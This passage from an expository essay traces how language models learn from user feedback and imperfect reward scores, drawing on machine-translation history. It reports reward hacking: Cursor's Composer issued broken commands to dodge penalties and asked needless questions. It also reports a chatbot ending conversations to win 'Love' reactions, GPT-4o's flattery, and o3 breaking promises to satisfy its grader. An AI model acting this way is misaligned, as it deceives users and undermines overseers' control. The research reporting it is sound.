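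Jin's team, mostly at Meta, showed a model its own reply and the user's complaint and asked it to write a better reply. The team then used DPO to train the model to prefer the new reply. Hancock's chatbot needed the user to supply a better answer, but a modern model can often work one out from a complaint. The projects are linked through Jason Weston, who worked on both and on BlenderBot 3.

With simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematics, this raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The team's best-known figure, a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, came from another version, which summarised each user's tastes, wrote 64 replies to a prompt and used an existing reward model to choose the best and worst. That figure is therefore weak evidence about learning from complaints. For the real conversations, the team also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new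 ones from a Llama model but kept the users' messages, so some complaints may not fit the replies they follow. The team found it essential to filter out poor data.

Kleine Buening and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, skipped the rewriting. They calculated how likely each token of the original reply was, then showed the model the user's next message and calculated it again. The reward for each token is

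log( p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation) )

In one of their examples, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. Suppose the probability of "water" after "YES" was 60% before the model saw the objection and 3% afterwards. The reward for that token is log(0.03/0.60), or −3.0, so training makes it less likely. If "YES" rose from 70% to 90%, its reward is +0.25. When the next message is on another subject, the two probabilities hardly differ and the model learns almost nothing. Lawrence and Riezler had also given each word its own reward in 2018, but their users had to mark the mistakes on a form.

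Training on 14,000 conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score for following precise instructions from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The 14,000 conversations came from a selection of about 3% of WildChat in which users had reacted to the replies. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on mathematics and coding.

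Learning from ChatGPT's logs also brought back the problem of missing propensities, since WildChat doesn't record the probability (propensity) that ChatGPT gave to each token. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained without correcting for this and acknowledged the resulting bias. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler had done something similar in 2017 when they set every propensity to 1. The related-work section of the 2026 paper mentions none of the translation studies, so this looks like a rediscovery. It does cite work on spontaneous user feedback by Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend, who had criticised reinforcement learning for translation in 2019.

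Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't separate sincere corrections from attempts to steer the model towards bad behaviour. Even sincere messages are hard to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complicated ones.

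Companies can test such methods on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a "Love" reaction. The test compared a baseline with two versions, one that gave this prediction moderate weight and one that gave it heavy weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Users left more Love reactions as the weight increased, but the heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Jaques's chatbots had failed in a similar way, as had GPT-4o when it flattered users.

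In 2020, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence wrote that commercial systems did not learn while running. Cursor, which makes programming software, now comes close to this with a method that Daily Dose of Data Science says was announced in March 2026. It turns users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor's reason for learning from real users is that they are much harder to simulate than their computers. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands and to put off risky edits by asking needless questions.

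These gains are small, but the method suits programming better than conversation because programmers who keep an edit have usually judged whether it works. People can enjoy a reply without knowing whether it is true.

Some recent papers on user feedback cite the early studies. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), about a small model that learns from its users during deployment, cites the eBay study, and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) cites Hancock's study.

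### Optimising an imperfect score

eBay's team had watched its reward model's predicted ratings rise while the translations stayed the same. OpenAI researchers later measured how this kind of failure develops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model chose between pairs of answers, and its choices trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the gold one.

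Translation researchers had used BLEU to simulate human feedback for the same reason. Gao and colleagues, however, wanted to study what happens when the reward is wrong, so they needed one score to train on and another to treat as the true reward.

One way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

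d · (α − β · d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Beyond about 1,400 answers, the search increasingly finds answers that the small model overrates. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula using up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows d · (α − β · log d), which also rises and then falls.

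Larger reward models were harder to exploit, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons. The Heidelberg translation study had 400 comparisons. Its task was narrower and it added simulated ratings, so the threshold may not apply to it, but the gap fits the suspicion that the study had too few judgments.

Jaques had used the KL penalty to keep chatbots from exploiting their rewards. In Gao's experiments, the penalty surprisingly worked no better than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The team cautioned that other training settings might give a different result. Collecting new judgments during training looked more promising. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra β · d · log k points, provided α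 and β stay the same from round to round.

Gao and colleagues discuss earlier research on flawed rewards but none from translation, so their finding doesn't seem to derive from eBay's failure, despite the resemblance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve from Gao's team also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the team never found an equally clear rule for the number of comparisons.

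The team also left out the possibility of a model deliberately manipulating its reward model, because the models of 2022 were too weak to do so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior closer to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. A grader here is any automatic process that scores the model's output.

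Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

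| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

With either set of beliefs, the late version usually acted on its beliefs about what the grader wanted rather than what OpenAI's leadership wanted. Across 14 other coding tests, beliefs about the grader also tended to become more influential during training, while the influence of beliefs about other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, training a public model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 results are for a model that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, and the promise test covers only two points in its training.

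This only distantly resembles the problem with BLEU. A translation system trained on BLEU learned habits that happened to score well, but it had no beliefs about BLEU to change. Late in its training, o3 behaved differently when the researchers swapped its beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted.

### Evaluation lessons from translation

Translation researchers' long reliance on automatic scores had hidden some of the value of human feedback, but they had also learned a lot about how such scores mislead. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) wrote *Déjà Vu* to pass these lessons on to people who test language models in many languages.

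Many of these tests use machine-translated prompts, although translation researchers know that translated text can distort results. To measure the effect, Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 prompts written in five languages and had several systems translate them into another language and back. GPT-4o then judged answers from Cohere's Aya Expanse and Google's Gemma 2. Aya's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 18 percentage points on the original prompts and by an average of 32 points on the translated ones, possibly because it had been trained on more translated text. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere or Google, and their result suggests that Cohere's own model had been benefiting from a flaw in the tests.

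They also reexamined an earlier comparison of Aya with a Qwen model on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. Aya led by 49 points on average and by 93 in Hebrew, but trailed by 21 in English. A few prompts were enough to show a reliable difference in Hebrew, but even 300 were too few in Chinese. Most of the multilingual tests they surveyed had fewer than 500 prompts per language, whereas translation contests need about 1,500 sentences to rank systems of similar quality.

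Translation researchers didn't always follow their own advice. Kreutzer and colleagues cite Marie's survey as showing that researchers made only moderate use of significance tests. The field also once relied on a single score, BLEU, both to train models and to evaluate them. That experience matters especially for AI judges, which developers now often use for both purposes.

### Who gets the credit?

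Khanh Nguyen, lead author of the 2017 paper on training translation systems with simulated ratings, complained on the Alignment Forum that a survey of learning from human feedback was missing "several key citations". Nguyen described the 2017 paper as the first to show "the potential of using noisy rating feedback to train text generators". Stephen Casper, replying for the survey team, promised to consider adding it and the other papers Nguyen listed.

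The claim by Nguyen's team to be first depends on the word "noisy", because Heidelberg researchers had already trained translation systems on simulated scores without added errors. None of these experiments trained a system on real human ratings.

Nguyen's complaint that histories omit the early translation and dialogue papers is fair, but Ouyang and colleagues did cite them in the InstructGPT paper. In later work, the influence of this research is often clearest in papers by people who had done it, such as Kreutzer in *Back to Basics* and *Déjà Vu*, and Weston in Meta's study of user conversations. Other researchers were more likely to start from InstructGPT or DPO and work back to the same problems.

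The translation researchers deserve credit for their early work on single-reply rewards, noisy ratings and learning from logs, however much it influenced later methods. A survey that leaves them out gives a false impression of when people first studied these problems. Their influence was strongest for REINFORCE, but *ReMax* suggests that others would have simplified PPO without them.
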